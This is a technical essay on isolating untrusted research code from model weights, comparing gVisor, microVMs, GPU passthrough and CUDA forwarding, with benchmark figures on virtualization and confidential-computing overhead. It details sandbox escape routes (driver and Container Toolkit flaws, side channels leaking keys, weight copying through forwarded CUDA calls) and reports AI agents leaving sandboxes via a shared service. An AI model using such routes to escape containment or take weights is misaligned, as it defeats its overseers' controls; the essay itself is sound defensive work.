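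Loading many small files is slow because each one needs separate calls to open, read and close it. Suppose a sandbox adds 20 microseconds to each opening. A 100 GB dataset stored as a million small files would take 20 seconds longer to open, while the same data in 100 large files would take 2 milliseconds longer. Packing many training examples into each file therefore removes most of the delay. Starting Python has a similar problem because each import involves searching for files and opening them. *Improved gVisor file system performance for GKE, Cloud Run, App Engine* (Ranjan and Voznika, 2023) lists Python programs with many imports among those that gained from a redesign of gVisor's file system. The old design needed at least three messages to the Gofer to look up a file three levels deep, and the redesign needed only one.

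gVisor's developers have cut these costs a good deal. Ranjan (2023), in *Rootfs Overlay*, described keeping a container's changes to its own files inside the sandbox. The time for a file-system stress test fell from 262.79 seconds to 3.18, though Ranjan warned against expecting such gains in real programs. In a more realistic test, building a C++ library, the sandbox's overhead halved. Giving the Sentry direct access to files then reduced the running time of gVisor's real-world benchmarks by 12%. Older studies of the Gofer, such as the one by Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, predate all of this and are a poor guide to current costs.

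Some evidence also comes from working systems. Engineers at Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, reported through gVisor (2021) that overhead was less than 1% for 70% of their applications and less than 3% for another 25%. They had put considerable effort into removing bottlenecks, so a new user might see higher overhead. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents in healthcare, put gVisor's overhead at roughly 20–40% for sequential file reads and 2–5 milliseconds for each new network connection. Neither mattered much there, because each request to a model took between half a second and three seconds.

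Even the 40% figure would probably be harmless for text training, because the example model needs only 3.2 MB of tokens per second across the whole cluster and a data loader can read ahead. Images and video involve far more data and often many more files. MicroVMs with a virtual disk have an advantage here because the guest kernel can serve repeated reads from its own memory. Google recommends microVMs for programs that perform many small file operations.

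### The argument over gVisor and microVMs

OpenAI's 2024 post on its research machines named gVisor as the sandbox for some higher-risk tasks. In July 2026, an engineer who works on the company's reinforcement-learning and agent infrastructure argued for microVMs instead. In *From fork() to Fleet*, Bhardwaj (2026) pointed out that gVisor's Sentry and Gofer run directly on the host kernel. An attacker who takes over either one can then attack the host kernel, and AI models are getting better at finding and combining flaws. In a microVM, an attacker can control the entire guest kernel without controlling any part of the host.

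Bhardwaj also argued from experience that teams try containers and gVisor first, then discover that their agents need a complete Linux machine. He accepted that microVMs are slower, share memory less easily and make GPU access harder, but still preferred them because "system tricks can cover performance issues, but they cannot hide security breaches". His former team at Google wrote crosvm, which Firecracker descends from, so he knows the technology well but is not a neutral judge.

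gVisor's developers don't accept that virtualization hardware settles the question. A microVM also depends on the host kernel, because KVM is part of it. The *Security Model* observes that code in the host kernel that imitates devices can be more complicated than a simple system call, and that the program running the virtual machine often has no sandbox of its own. Firecracker's jailer largely meets the second objection. The developers also contrast the Sentry's memory-safe code with the ordinary Linux kernel inside most virtual machines. This seems to me the weakest of their points, since the host should stay safe even if the guest kernel falls.

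They have a better case on compatibility than Bhardwaj allowed. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three AI agents, the Chrome browser and Docker itself inside gVisor, although one group of containers needed fixed network addresses to work. But a gVisor post on coding tasks lists missing system files and small differences from Linux's behavior among the possible reasons a task might fail only in gVisor. In reinforcement learning, such a failure could cause a grader to mark correct code as wrong and train the model on the mistake.

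Neither side gives a count of exploitable flaws in the two designs, and Bhardwaj acknowledged that attackers have escaped from virtual machines. It is more useful to compare what an attacker can reach after breaking the inner kernel. In gVisor that is the system calls the Sentry is permitted to make, and in Firecracker it is KVM and a handful of virtual devices. I think the microVM is somewhat safer, and gVisor's own introduction calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation". MicroVMs are therefore the better default for code that a model wrote. gVisor is a reasonable choice for very short jobs, and for rented machines that do not allow one virtual machine to run inside another. Of the two, Google supports only gVisor for GPU work.

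### Sharing a host with the weight process

The choice of sandbox matters most when untrusted code shares a host with the weight process. An attacker who escapes the sandbox and controls the host kernel can usually read decrypted weights in host memory and use the GPU driver to copy out the rest. If the sandbox is on a separate machine with no weights or keys, an attacker who escapes finds little worth stealing and must still break the weight process's interface over the network.

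Code on a shared host may also be able to steal data without escaping its sandbox. A CPU side channel lets one program infer another's data from its effects on shared hardware, for example by timing memory accesses. gVisor does not protect against this, and microVMs are also vulnerable. The *Security Model* gives the example of L1TF, a hardware flaw that an application in one virtual machine could use to attack another virtual machine on the same CPU core.

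Many CPUs run two threads on each core at the same time, which makes such leaks easier. Google turns this feature, called simultaneous multithreading (SMT), off by default for sandboxes on Intel machines and uses Linux core scheduling to control which gVisor programs share a core. Flatcar, a version of Linux for running containers, recommends turning SMT off on affected Intel processors if a physical server runs untrusted code outside a virtual machine, or if it runs untrusted virtual machines and the operator has no other protection. Turning SMT off reduces how much work a busy CPU can do.

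Shared files can also leak information. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) examined the page cache, where the host kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory. gVisor does not necessarily give each sandbox its own copies, so sandboxes started from the same container image may share them and expose timing differences to one another. A weight process should therefore not share image files with untrusted sandboxes on its host.

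Keys are at greater risk than weights because side channels tend to be slow. At an assumed 1 KB per second, leaking the example model's 2 TB would take about 63 years, while a 256-bit decryption key is only 32 bytes and would take a fraction of a second. An attacker with that key could decrypt a stolen checkpoint. (Leaks from all 1,024 hosts at once would cut the 63 years to 23 days, though training would have changed the weights many times by then.)

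Separate machines are an added expense, since GPU hosts often have spare CPU cores. Network traffic is less often a problem. An ordinary connection can easily carry all the training tokens and most answers. But a script that reads the example model's scores for the whole vocabulary would receive about 2.6 GB per second at 10,000 tokens per second. If the weight process sent only the hundred highest scores and their token numbers, the traffic would fall to 6 MB per second and reveal less about the model.

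Code that doesn't use the decrypted weights should therefore run, by default, on separate machines from those that hold them. Google applies a milder version of this rule. A standard cluster that uses Google's sandboxes must keep at least one machine without them, so that system services run apart from untrusted programs.

### Services that a sandbox can reach

A sandbox protects the machine underneath it, but not the databases, storage systems and other services that the code inside may contact. Google Cloud warns that these services need their own protection, because an attacker can try to break out through a flaw in one of them. The Stack reported that in July 2026 AI agents left OpenAI's sandboxes through a shared internal service. Any service that sandboxed code can reach is therefore part of the sandbox's boundary.

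The storage driver that connects a pod to its disk is easy to overlook. It runs outside the sandbox and may have privileged access to the host, so a flaw in it could compromise the whole machine even if the pod uses gVisor or a microVM.

Cloud machines also have a metadata service, which supplies information about the machine and can supply credentials. On Google's Kubernetes service, gVisor pods cannot reach the machine's metadata. MicroVM pods can reach it unless the operator blocks access with a network rule. A team that switched to microVMs for stronger isolation could accidentally give its pods access to this metadata.

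Services that connect to both sides of a weight boundary need the most care. Suppose the sandboxes and the weight process send logs to the same collector, and the collector can change settings on the machines that report to it. An attacker could take over the collector from a sandbox and use it to attack the weight process. Separate collectors would remove that route. Some services are harder to duplicate, such as the store from which the weight process reads training batches. The weight process should check data from it as strictly as it checks requests, and the store should have no permission to run commands on the weight process's machine.

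## Giving a sandboxed program access to a GPU

Some research code needs a GPU but not the protected weights. Examples include a filter that sorts training documents with a small classifier, a grader that runs its own model, and an early test of a new layer design. This code belongs in a sandbox, but giving it a GPU weakens the sandbox because the program has to send commands to a privileged driver, and the GPU can read and write memory without going through the CPU.

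gVisor handles this by checking the program's commands and passing them to the host's driver. Another method, passthrough, gives a virtual machine direct control of the whole GPU. A third leaves the GPU with a separate process, which carries out calls on the program's behalf.

### From a Python call to the GPU

When PyTorch code multiplies two matrices on an Nvidia GPU, it calls CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on GPUs. The CUDA library runs inside the program's process and has no special rights. It reaches the hardware by opening device files, which look like ordinary files but connect a program to a driver in the host kernel. gVisor's design document *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023) lists the main ones: `/dev/nvidiactl` for general control, a numbered file for each GPU, and `/dev/nvidia-uvm` for memory that the CPU and GPU share.

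CUDA sends commands through these files with a system call named `ioctl`. Each ioctl has a request number and usually the address of a block of parameters in the program's memory. For example, to create a buffer on the GPU, CUDA sends a request, and the driver returns a handle, which is a number that identifies the buffer in later requests. Some requests cover many commands. The parameters of `NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL`, for instance, include a second number that specifies which command to run.

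Most bulk data takes a different path. The program can ask the driver to map part of the GPU's memory into the program's address space, then read and write it with ordinary CPU instructions. It can also have the driver give the GPU direct access to part of the program's host memory. Neither method needs a system call for each piece of data, so a sandbox that intercepts system calls adds little delay but cannot inspect the data.

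### The driver as a way into the host

The part of the driver that receives these requests runs in the host kernel with full privileges. It also controls which memory the GPU can access for each program, so a mistake there can expose another program's data. GPU drivers are large and complicated. *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, Cambridge-led, 2025) cites one Linux GPU driver with more than three million lines of code. It also cites Google's finding that, of the nine Android zero-days recorded in 2023 that gave attackers extra privileges, four were in GPU drivers.

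The security company Quarkslab found two flaws in Nvidia's open-source Linux driver that any unprivileged program with access to the device files could trigger. The driver treated every block of memory it handled as belonging to a GPU, although one type does not, and a request involving that type crashed the driver partway through an operation (CVE-2025-23300). The crash left the driver using a record whose memory the host kernel had already freed (CVE-2025-23280). Quarkslab combined the flaws to read and write the host kernel's memory, which would expose the weights on any machine that also ran a weight process.

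Quarkslab's demonstration ran on a laptop and relied partly on the laptop's webcam driver, so it would not work unchanged on a typical GPU server. Nvidia released fixes for both flaws in October 2025. Quarkslab noted that Nvidia appeared to have applied its safer replacement for the second piece of faulty code in only one place. Other places might still be vulnerable if the driver crashed there, but Quarkslab did not test this.

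An ordinary container offers little protection against such flaws because it gives the program the real device files. The program can also bypass CUDA and send its own ioctls, including combinations that Nvidia's libraries would never produce.

### How gVisor's nvproxy works

gVisor's answer is nvproxy, a part of the Sentry that imitates Nvidia's device files. Suppose a sandboxed program asks CUDA for 1 GB of GPU memory. CUDA sends an ioctl, which gVisor intercepts like any other system call. The Sentry checks whether it knows the request and refuses it if not. Otherwise, it copies the parameters into its own memory, along with anything they point to, and sends a new ioctl to the host driver. When the driver answers, the Sentry copies the result back to the program.

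gVisor's developers have to write support for each request by hand. luiscape (2026), in *Adds device, ioctls, and new CapProfiling capability*, proposed supporting Nsight, Nvidia's tools for finding out why GPU code is slow. One of the new requests contains the address of a list of operations on the GPU's registers, so the Sentry needs special code to copy the list and replace the address with its own. An automatic check then failed because the proposal named a data structure that did not exist in Nvidia's driver.

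This work reduces what an attacker can reach, since the program can make only the requests that someone has implemented. It also keeps gVisor's usual protection for the rest of the host kernel. But a flaw in the driver's handling of a permitted request is still a flaw in the host kernel. Google Cloud tells customers that gVisor does not protect against every vulnerability in Nvidia's driver. In 2023, gVisor's developers could not estimate how many such flaws their checks would stop, because Nvidia published too little detail about them.

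The design document's non-goals also include isolation between GPU workloads "beyond that provided by the driver and hardware". The Sentry checks a program's requests to the driver but not the GPU kernels the program runs, and the program can directly access the GPU memory that the driver maps for it. If two programs share a GPU, Nvidia's driver and the GPU itself have to isolate them from each other.

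### What nvproxy does not check

An attacker who takes over the Sentry can send commands that nvproxy would have refused. The seccomp filter around the Sentry can limit which ioctl numbers it sends, but not the parameters that an ioctl keeps in memory. The filter can therefore allow or block `NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL` as a whole, but not individual commands inside it. CUDA needs this request, so the filter has to allow it with any of its many commands.

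The Sentry itself has also forwarded some commands without checking their contents. In April 2026, ibondarenko1 pointed out in *nvproxy*, proposed code change 12921, that nvproxy had specific handling for 183 control commands but simply forwarded two other groups. A program could use each command in those groups to send up to 1 MB of arbitrary data to the host driver. The proposal would have made nvproxy reject both groups. gVisor's equivalent of nvproxy for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, checks the parameters of every request and refuses unknown ones.

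A gVisor maintainer supported the idea but was not sure that normal CUDA programs would still work. At least one group of commands was still in use with version 525 of Nvidia's driver, though most users on Google's Kubernetes service had since moved to version 580 or later. ibondarenko1 had suggested allowing individual commands again, with proper checks, if some programs needed them. The maintainer replied that the commands are undocumented, so gVisor's developers do not know which parameters are valid. On April 11 the proposal was still open, and the maintainer had asked a colleague for an opinion.

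I think rejecting the commands by default is right for untrusted research code. A failed CUDA call causes some inconvenience, and the operator can run a test suite on the exact driver version in use before turning the commands off. If a program needs one of the commands, the operator can run that program on a machine that has nothing worth stealing.

### Driver versions and speed

Nvidia requires its CUDA libraries and kernel driver to have matching versions and does not promise to keep the interface between them stable, so the layout of a request may change in the next release. gVisor's *nvproxy.go* (2023), part of its source code, does not start GPU support if it does not support the driver's version. This is sensible because a wrong guess about the layout could send the driver the wrong data, but when Nvidia fixes an urgent security flaw in the driver, the operator may have to wait for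 a version of gVisor that supports the fixed release. Google Cloud supports only the latest and the default driver for each version of its Kubernetes service.

Most GPU arithmetic should run at normal speed under gVisor's nvproxy, because the Sentry handles requests to the driver and not the calculations. Copies from the GPU into ordinary host memory have sometimes been slower. A contributor who found the slowdown "affecting many of our user workloads" submitted a code change to gVisor meant to fix it.

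### GPU limits in Google's sandboxes

Google Cloud's Kubernetes service uses gVisor to sandbox programs. When sandboxed programs use a GPU, Google supports only CUDA programs and certain GPU models. It also warns against time-sharing, in which several pods take turns on a GPU, because the GPU does not fully isolate them from one another. Each sandbox therefore needs at least one GPU to itself, which wastes most of the GPU's time if a grader uses it for only a few seconds each minute.

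Networking is a bigger limit for training. Large training runs use RDMA, which transfers data between the memories of two machines without involving their CPUs. gVisor does not necessarily support RDMA, or IMEX, Nvidia's system for sharing GPU memory between machines. Without RDMA, GPUs on different machines would have to exchange data through the hosts' ordinary networking, which is usually much slower. Google may add particular features when customers ask for them.

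These gaps matter less if the weight boundary is in the right place. In a run of the example model, the program that spans 1,024 hosts is the weight process, which is trusted and doesn't have to run inside gVisor. Most weight-free code needs one GPU or none. The main exception is a researcher's code for training a new design from scratch on many machines, which is untrusted but uses no protected weights. A separate cluster without a sandbox around each program may be the most practical choice for that work, as long as the cluster holds nothing valuable and has no route to the protected machines.

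### Escapes during container set-up

A container needs device files and Nvidia's libraries inside it to use a GPU, and on most systems the Nvidia Container Toolkit puts them there. The toolkit runs on the host with high privileges and processes files from the container image, the software package from which the container starts. An attacker who can supply an image can therefore attack the toolkit before the program inside the container starts.

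The security company Wiz found such a flaw in September 2024 (CVE-2024-0132). The toolkit checked a file's location in the image and used it later, but a malicious image could change what was there in between. The toolkit then gave the container access to the host's entire file system. The access was read-only, but it included a connection to the service that starts containers, which let the attacker take over the host. At some cloud providers, Wiz could take over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. Nvidia's first patch was incomplete, and the full fix came in version 1.17.4.

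The flaw also affected gVisor. A malicious image could make the host's files appear inside the sandbox, although on some Linux systems an attacker would have to change the last step of taking control of the host. The Sentry did not protect the host at this stage because the mistake happened in the toolkit, outside the sandbox.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described a second escape, which Nvidia fixed in July 2025 (CVE-2025-23266). One of the toolkit's privileged set-up programs inherited settings from the container image, so a malicious image defined in only three lines could use them to run its own code as root on the host.

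Both attacks required control of the image. A laboratory can reduce the risk by letting researchers supply scripts but not images, and by building every image itself from approved parts. Someone could still plant malicious files in an approved part. Wiz, which sells cloud security products, recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, and its advice follows from the flaws. If the toolkit runs inside a virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from the container gets only as far as the guest.

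### Passing a whole GPU to a virtual machine

Passthrough also moves Nvidia's driver into the guest. The host disconnects the GPU from its own Nvidia driver and connects it to `vfio-pci`, a small Linux driver that makes the device available to a virtual machine. The program running the virtual machine then gives the guest access to the GPU's controls, and the guest kernel loads Nvidia's driver as it would on a physical machine. The guest's driver handles ioctls from Python programs in the guest, and most commands and data go to the GPU without involving the host.

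A GPU can read and write host memory directly, so the guest could in principle tell it to copy memory that belongs to the host or another guest. The IOMMU, a hardware unit between devices and memory, prevents this by checking each of the GPU's accesses against a list, set by the host, that covers only the guest's own memory. For this reason, ShadowCurse's (2026) documentation for a proposed passthrough feature in Firecracker requires an IOMMU. The IOMMU cannot isolate some devices from one another, so the host has to assign these to the same virtual machine as a group.

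Under this arrangement, Quarkslab's two flaws would give an attacker control of the guest kernel but not the host kernel. To reach the host kernel, the attacker would also need a flaw in KVM, in the program that runs the virtual machine, in the IOMMU's settings, or in the hardware. The attacker would still control everything in the guest, including the GPU and its memory. Passthrough therefore protects a weight process elsewhere on the host, but not weights in the guest GPU's memory.

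Kata can use passthrough outside Google's service. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes the components involved. One binds every GPU on the machine to the `vfio-pci` driver, another reports the available GPUs to Kubernetes, and a third supplies a suitable guest kernel. Because the first component takes all the GPUs, ordinary containers on that machine can't use any, so it makes sense to reserve whole machines for passthrough.

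Switching a GPU between the host and a virtual machine is possible but awkward. *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough*, a Kubernetes guide to attaching GPUs to virtual machines, relies on features that are still in alpha and off by default. Monitoring software on the host can also prevent the switch by keeping the GPU in use. The guide recommends disabling Nvidia's monitoring service first, although newer versions of the service can release the GPU automatically.

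### Resetting the GPU between users

A virtual machine that receives a GPU should not find anything left by the previous one, such as data in the GPU's memory or altered settings. The host therefore has to reset the GPU between users, but a reset can fail. Courbot (2026), in *gpu*, a set of changes to a new Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs, described a bug in the built-in firmware of Blackwell GPUs that sometimes leaves the GPU unusable after a reset until the whole machine restarts.

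Courbot, an Nvidia engineer, was working on unloading the new driver, not passthrough, but a virtual machine system that relies on the same reset could have the same problem. On a host with eight GPUs, one failed reset could interrupt work on the other seven. This is a good reason to keep a GPU with one team for a long time instead of handing it to a new virtual machine for every short task. A team whose tasks are equally trusted can reuse the same virtual machine, though a compromised task could then affect later ones.

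### Where Firecracker stands

Firecracker's developers have been working toward GPU support, and their minimum goal was to pass through and use a single physical GPU. An early prototype had to set aside all of a guest's memory at start-up because the GPU might access any part of it at any time. The prototype also could not transfer data directly between two devices.

ShadowCurse's proposal would add general passthrough, including for GPUs, but it was still open in June 2026. Its restrictions also remove some of Firecracker's advantages. Firecracker cannot save and restore a microVM that has a physical device attached, because it has no way to read the device's full internal state. An operator therefore can't prepare one microVM with the driver and libraries loaded and then start many copies. The proposal also hides the feature that lets some devices appear as several smaller ones, so each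 GPU can serve only one microVM.

A host with eight GPUs could run at most eight of these microVMs anyway, so the memory problem matters less than the slow starts. A research group that wants thousands of short GPU jobs would spend much of its time starting guests and loading drivers, or would have to keep guests running between jobs.

For now, Firecracker is best for code that runs only on the CPU, including reinforcement-learning environments that query a model on a separate inference server.

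### Forwarding CUDA calls to another process

A program can also use CUDA without access to the GPU's device files by loading a substitute library with the same functions as CUDA. When the program allocates a buffer, the substitute sends the function's name and arguments to a separate process that can access the GPU. That process checks the message, calls the real CUDA library and returns a handle. The program later uses the handle to copy data into the buffer or run a GPU kernel on it. The two processes can be on the same machine, with large inputs in shared memory, or on different machines.

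The sandbox doesn't need Nvidia's driver or Container Toolkit, so an attacker can't use the toolkit flaws that Wiz found if the operator builds the owner's image. The flaws that Quarkslab found would be harder to reach, because the sandboxed program can't send ioctls directly and has to find a CUDA call that makes the owner send the harmful one. But the owner becomes a large piece of trusted code. It includes Nvidia's CUDA library, which has to process GPU code that the untrusted program supplies, and an attacker who takes over the owner can attack the host driver directly.

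The delay depends on how often the program has to wait for a reply. Suppose forwarding adds 10 microseconds to each call. A program running matrix multiplications that take 10 milliseconds each would slow down by only about 0.1%. A small language model might run 1,000 GPU kernels to produce one token in 10 milliseconds. Waiting for a reply to each would add 10 milliseconds per token and halve its speed. The substitute library can avoid most of this delay by sending many calls together and waiting only when the program needs a result.

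The Cambridge-led paper provides a rough check on these figures, though it measured a different design. Metzger and colleagues left the programming library in the application but moved the driver for an Arm Mali GPU out of the operating system's kernel and into an ordinary process. General computing programs took 7.9% longer on average. The slowdown ranged from 0.1% to 48.2%, depending partly on how often a program submitted work to the GPU. Full CUDA forwarding sends more kinds of calls between processes, so it could slow programs more unless the library groups the calls well.

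Their purpose was to limit the damage from a faulty or malicious driver. An attacker who takes over the driver process does not automatically control the operating system. The researchers also moved control of the GPU's memory tables into a separate, trusted component, because a compromised driver could otherwise give the GPU access to any memory. A second version used CHERI, experimental processor hardware that attaches limits to each memory address a program uses. This version kept the driver and the application in one address space without letting either read the other's memory freely, which reduced the average overhead to 6% and the worst case to 36.6%.

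This approach would address the main weakness of nvproxy and CUDA forwarding, which is that both still depend on a privileged driver in the host kernel. However, it isn't available for the GPUs that laboratories use. The prototype ran on an experimental Arm computer, and Nvidia's server driver also has to move memory between the CPU and GPU and manage the links between GPUs. For the next few years, a separate machine or passthrough is a more realistic way to contain a driver flaw.

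### Why the weights need their own GPU

CUDA forwarding alone does not keep the weights from the research program, even if the process that owns the GPU also holds the model. CUDA includes a function for copying GPU memory back to the host. If the owner forwards every CUDA call, the research program can use this function to copy the weights without exploiting any flaw.

If the program can supply its own GPU kernels, the owner cannot protect the weights just by refusing to copy buffers that contain them. A kernel that can read the weights could copy them into an ordinary results buffer, which the program could then request. The owner would have to run the program's kernels in a separate GPU memory space, where they cannot reach the weights, or accept only kernels that someone has approved. Using a separate memory space rules out research that needs a new operation on the weights, and approving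 kernels requires a way to decide what a kernel can read.

Sharing a GPU carries some risk even when programs have separate memory spaces. The proposal to support Nsight in gVisor made profiling an optional permission because measurements of a GPU's activity can leak information between containers that share it. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs use a GPU at once, protects each program's memory from the others but does not isolate errors, so a bug in a researcher's script could interrupt the weight process. gVisor's developers were unsure whether sandboxed programs could use the service safely.

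Research code that needs a GPU but no weights should therefore have a separate GPU, preferably on a separate machine. MicroVMs have a greater advantage over gVisor for GPU work than for CPU work, because passthrough also confines an exploit of a flaw in Nvidia's driver to the guest. If gVisor is used for convenience, the host should have no weights or keys.

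## What virtual machines cost distributed training

Cloud companies run large training jobs inside virtual machines that control their GPUs directly, and some publish how long the jobs take. In the two closest comparisons between companies, training in virtual machines took 2.0% and 2.4% longer than on bare metal, where the operating system runs directly on the hardware. Encrypting a job's data so that the host can't read it slows training more, by about 10–13% on eight GPUs. But all of these tests kept the research code and the weights in the same virtual machine, so they don't show how much separating the two would slow training.

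### Where a virtual machine loses time

Ordinary arithmetic runs at nearly full speed in a virtual machine, but finding data in memory can take longer. The guest kernel maps each address a program uses to what looks like a location in physical memory, and the CPU then translates that into a real location. The CPU caches recent translations, so the extra step matters mainly when a program accesses scattered locations across a large amount of memory.

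Address lookups can also slow network cards. A card assigned to a guest gets real memory addresses from the IOMMU, the unit that limits which memory a device can access, and keeps recent ones in a small cache. *Alibaba Stellar* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the network behind Alibaba's AI cloud, puts the cache's capacity at tens of thousands of pages, the blocks in which computers manage memory. Ten thousand ordinary 4 KB pages cover only 40 MB, while the same number of 2 MB pages covers 20 GB, so large pages remove most of the lookups. In the paper's worst-case test with 4 KB pages, transfers between GPUs on two servers slowed from 190 gigabits per second to about 150 once messages exceeded 32 MB.

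Interrupts, the signals that devices send to the CPU when they finish a task, can also cause delays. In older designs, each interrupt stops the guest while the host passes the signal on. Newer processors can deliver many of them straight to the guest, and fast network software often avoids interrupts by checking memory for results.

A virtual machine can also hide the layout of the hardware. In a typical server with two CPUs and eight GPUs, each GPU is closer to one CPU and to one network card. Without this information, software in the guest may send data by a slower route. The operator can expose the real layout to the guest and pin each virtual CPU to a physical core. Lu and colleagues pinned virtual CPUs to cores in their network tests.

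### Getting RDMA into a virtual machine

Passthrough gives a guest its GPUs, but a large training run also needs RDMA between guests on different hosts. SR-IOV, a feature of many network cards, lets one physical card appear as several "virtual functions". The host assigns one to each guest, and the guest can then send data without involving the host's software. With GPUDirect RDMA, the card also reads and writes GPU memory directly, so data can travel between GPUs on different hosts without being copied to ordinary memory. Two earlier research designs sent this traffic through the part of the CPU that connects devices to memory. In Alibaba's test, they reached 141 gigabits per second, compared with 393 for Stellar, which sends data directly between the card and the GPU.

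Alibaba built Stellar after years of trouble with SR-IOV. The company runs customers' jobs in "secure containers", each with its own microVM. Changing the number of virtual functions on its network cards required removing all the existing ones first, and each virtual function used 2.4 GB of memory. On one server model, only 32 virtual functions could use GPUDirect RDMA, although some inference servers ran more than 100 containers. That limit hardly matters to a training job that uses a whole host, but it would affect a laboratory that wants to run many small research jobs on each machine.

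Start-up was slow too. A host sometimes moves a guest's memory, and a device that still uses the old address would then read or write the wrong data. To prevent this, the host has to pin the guest's memory (fix it in place) before any RDMA starts. Pinning 1.6 TB typically took 390 seconds. *FastIOV* (2025), a separate paper on secure containers, describes the same trade-off between passthrough's fast networking and its slower start-up.

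Stellar pins each block of memory only when a device first needs it. In Alibaba's test, this cut the start-up time of a container with 1.6 TiB of memory from 305 seconds to 20. The paper claims a 15-fold improvement in some places and a 30-fold one in another, but this test supports the 15-fold figure. If all 1,024 hosts in the example model's run started such a container at once, their 8,192 GPUs would lose 694 GPU-hours with the slower start and 46 with the faster one. Either loss is small in a run that lasts months, but a five-minute start doubles the time a researcher needs for a five-minute experiment.

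Stellar achieves this speed with some additional trusted code. It routes connection setup requests through software on the host, which checks them, while bulk data moves directly between the guest and the card. All of a card's virtual devices share one identity on the server's internal connections, so Stellar relies on checks in the card and its driver to keep guests out of one another's memory. Lu and colleagues also had to fix an error in which a GPU trying to read its own commands could follow an outdated address to a control register on the network card. The error caused crashes rather than theft, but code that manages direct memory access helps keep guests apart.

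### Training times in virtual machines and on bare metal

Alibaba compared training times in secure and ordinary containers on 256 GPUs. It trained language models with 7 billion to 175 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The researchers scattered the job across the cluster to put more load on the network. Training times were "nearly identical", though the paper gives no percentage. This is the best-controlled comparison available because both kinds of container used the same network system, but Alibaba was testing its own product.

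The paper's headline claim that Stellar speeds up training by as much as 14% comes from a test in ordinary containers, not virtual machines. The test ran on 1,024 GPUs and compared Stellar, which spread traffic over 128 network paths, with a commercial card that did not. The average gain was 6% when the job was scattered and 0.72% when the scheduler placed communicating GPUs close together.

The largest comparison comes from MLPerf Training, a benchmark in which companies measure how long their systems take to train a given model to a set quality. In November 2023, Microsoft used 10,752 H100 GPUs in 1,344 virtual machines to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Microsoft's *Azure sets a scale record in large language model training* reports a time of four minutes, 2% longer than Nvidia's 3.92 minutes on the same number of GPUs on bare metal. Each company tuned its own system, and a run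 this short is weak evidence about failures or irregular delays over several months.

The 2026 round allows a smaller comparison on newer hardware. The cloud company Lambda reported training Llama 3.1 8B in 11.59 minutes on 72 GB300 GPUs on bare metal, in its statement in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026). Nebius, a competitor that uses virtual machines, took 2.4% longer (11.87 minutes) on the same number and type of GPUs, according to its *MLPerf® Training 6.0*. In two other benchmarks on 72 GPUs, Nebius finished within 0.8% and 3.1% of the fastest result.

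Differences this small could easily come from tuning. AMD reported that its partners' results on its GPUs were within 6% of its own, so some of those gaps may have been larger than the one between Nebius and Lambda. Nebius also had the fastest time in two benchmarks on single servers with eight B300 GPUs. In inference tests, Microsoft's virtual machines ran at 0.99 to 1.05 times the speed of bare metal, and virtualization is unlikely to have made them faster. The evidence therefore suggests that virtualization slows a well-tuned system by a few percent at most, but the evidence is too imprecise to distinguish 1% from 3%.

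AWS did not take part in the 2026 round, and Google's statement contains no bare-metal comparison. Microsoft did not publish one that year either, but its account of training Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 GPUs helps explain why a slightly slower network need not slow training much. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark at Extreme Scale* (azinheidarshenas, 2026) reports that GPUs spent only about 20 milliseconds of each 1.27-second step waiting for traffic between racks, because most of that traffic moved while they were calculating. If virtualization made those waits 10% longer, the step would lengthen by less than 0.2%. Irregular delays are a bigger risk, because every GPU has to wait for the slowest one.

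A 90-day run of the example model on 8,192 GPUs uses 17.7 million GPU-hours. If Microsoft's 2% held for the whole run, virtual machines would add about 354,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8 days.

### The added cost of confidential computing

GPU confidential computing hides a virtual machine's data from the host by encrypting it when it leaves the protected parts of the CPU and GPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the resulting slowdown on a server with eight B200 GPUs. They compared confidential virtual machines with ordinary ones on the same hardware, so their measurements exclude any slowdown from virtualization itself. Both work at Confidential.ai, and the figures are the company's own.

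Traffic between the CPU and GPU slows down the most. In the current software, one CPU core per GPU does the encryption, which limited transfers to about 10 GB per second in one test. Elsewhere the paper gives 3.5 GB per second with encryption and 51.6 without, and it does not explain why the two speeds with encryption differ. If two such servers held the example model for inference, each GPU would need to load 125 GB of weights, which would take 2.4 seconds without encryption and between 12.5 and 36 seconds with it.

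That delay happens once in a long run, but it happens again every time a research team switches models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work in which swapping models took less time under ordinary execution.

Each command to the GPU also takes longer. Starting a GPU kernel took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, and the delay grew when all eight GPUs were in use. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates a language model and starts about 181 kernels per step. Confidential computing made it 2.4 times slower. When the program recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, a sequence that the GPU can run after a single command, the slowdown fell to 4%. Experimental code often starts kernels one at a time, so it may slow down more than a carefully tuned inference server.

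The table shows Asad and Grunseid's results for real models. Overhead is the loss in tokens generated per second for inference and the extra time per step for training.

| Task | GPUs | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Inference, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 | under 1% in most tests |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
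| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | about 3% |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14% |
| Training, 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
| Training, the same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |
| Training, 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% |

The standard inference software lost more than a third of its speed because the GPU had to wait while each new token went back to the CPU. The patch lets the GPU keep working during the transfer. With several GPUs, the largest delay comes from the encrypted traffic between them while the model reads a prompt, and a longer answer spreads that delay over more tokens.

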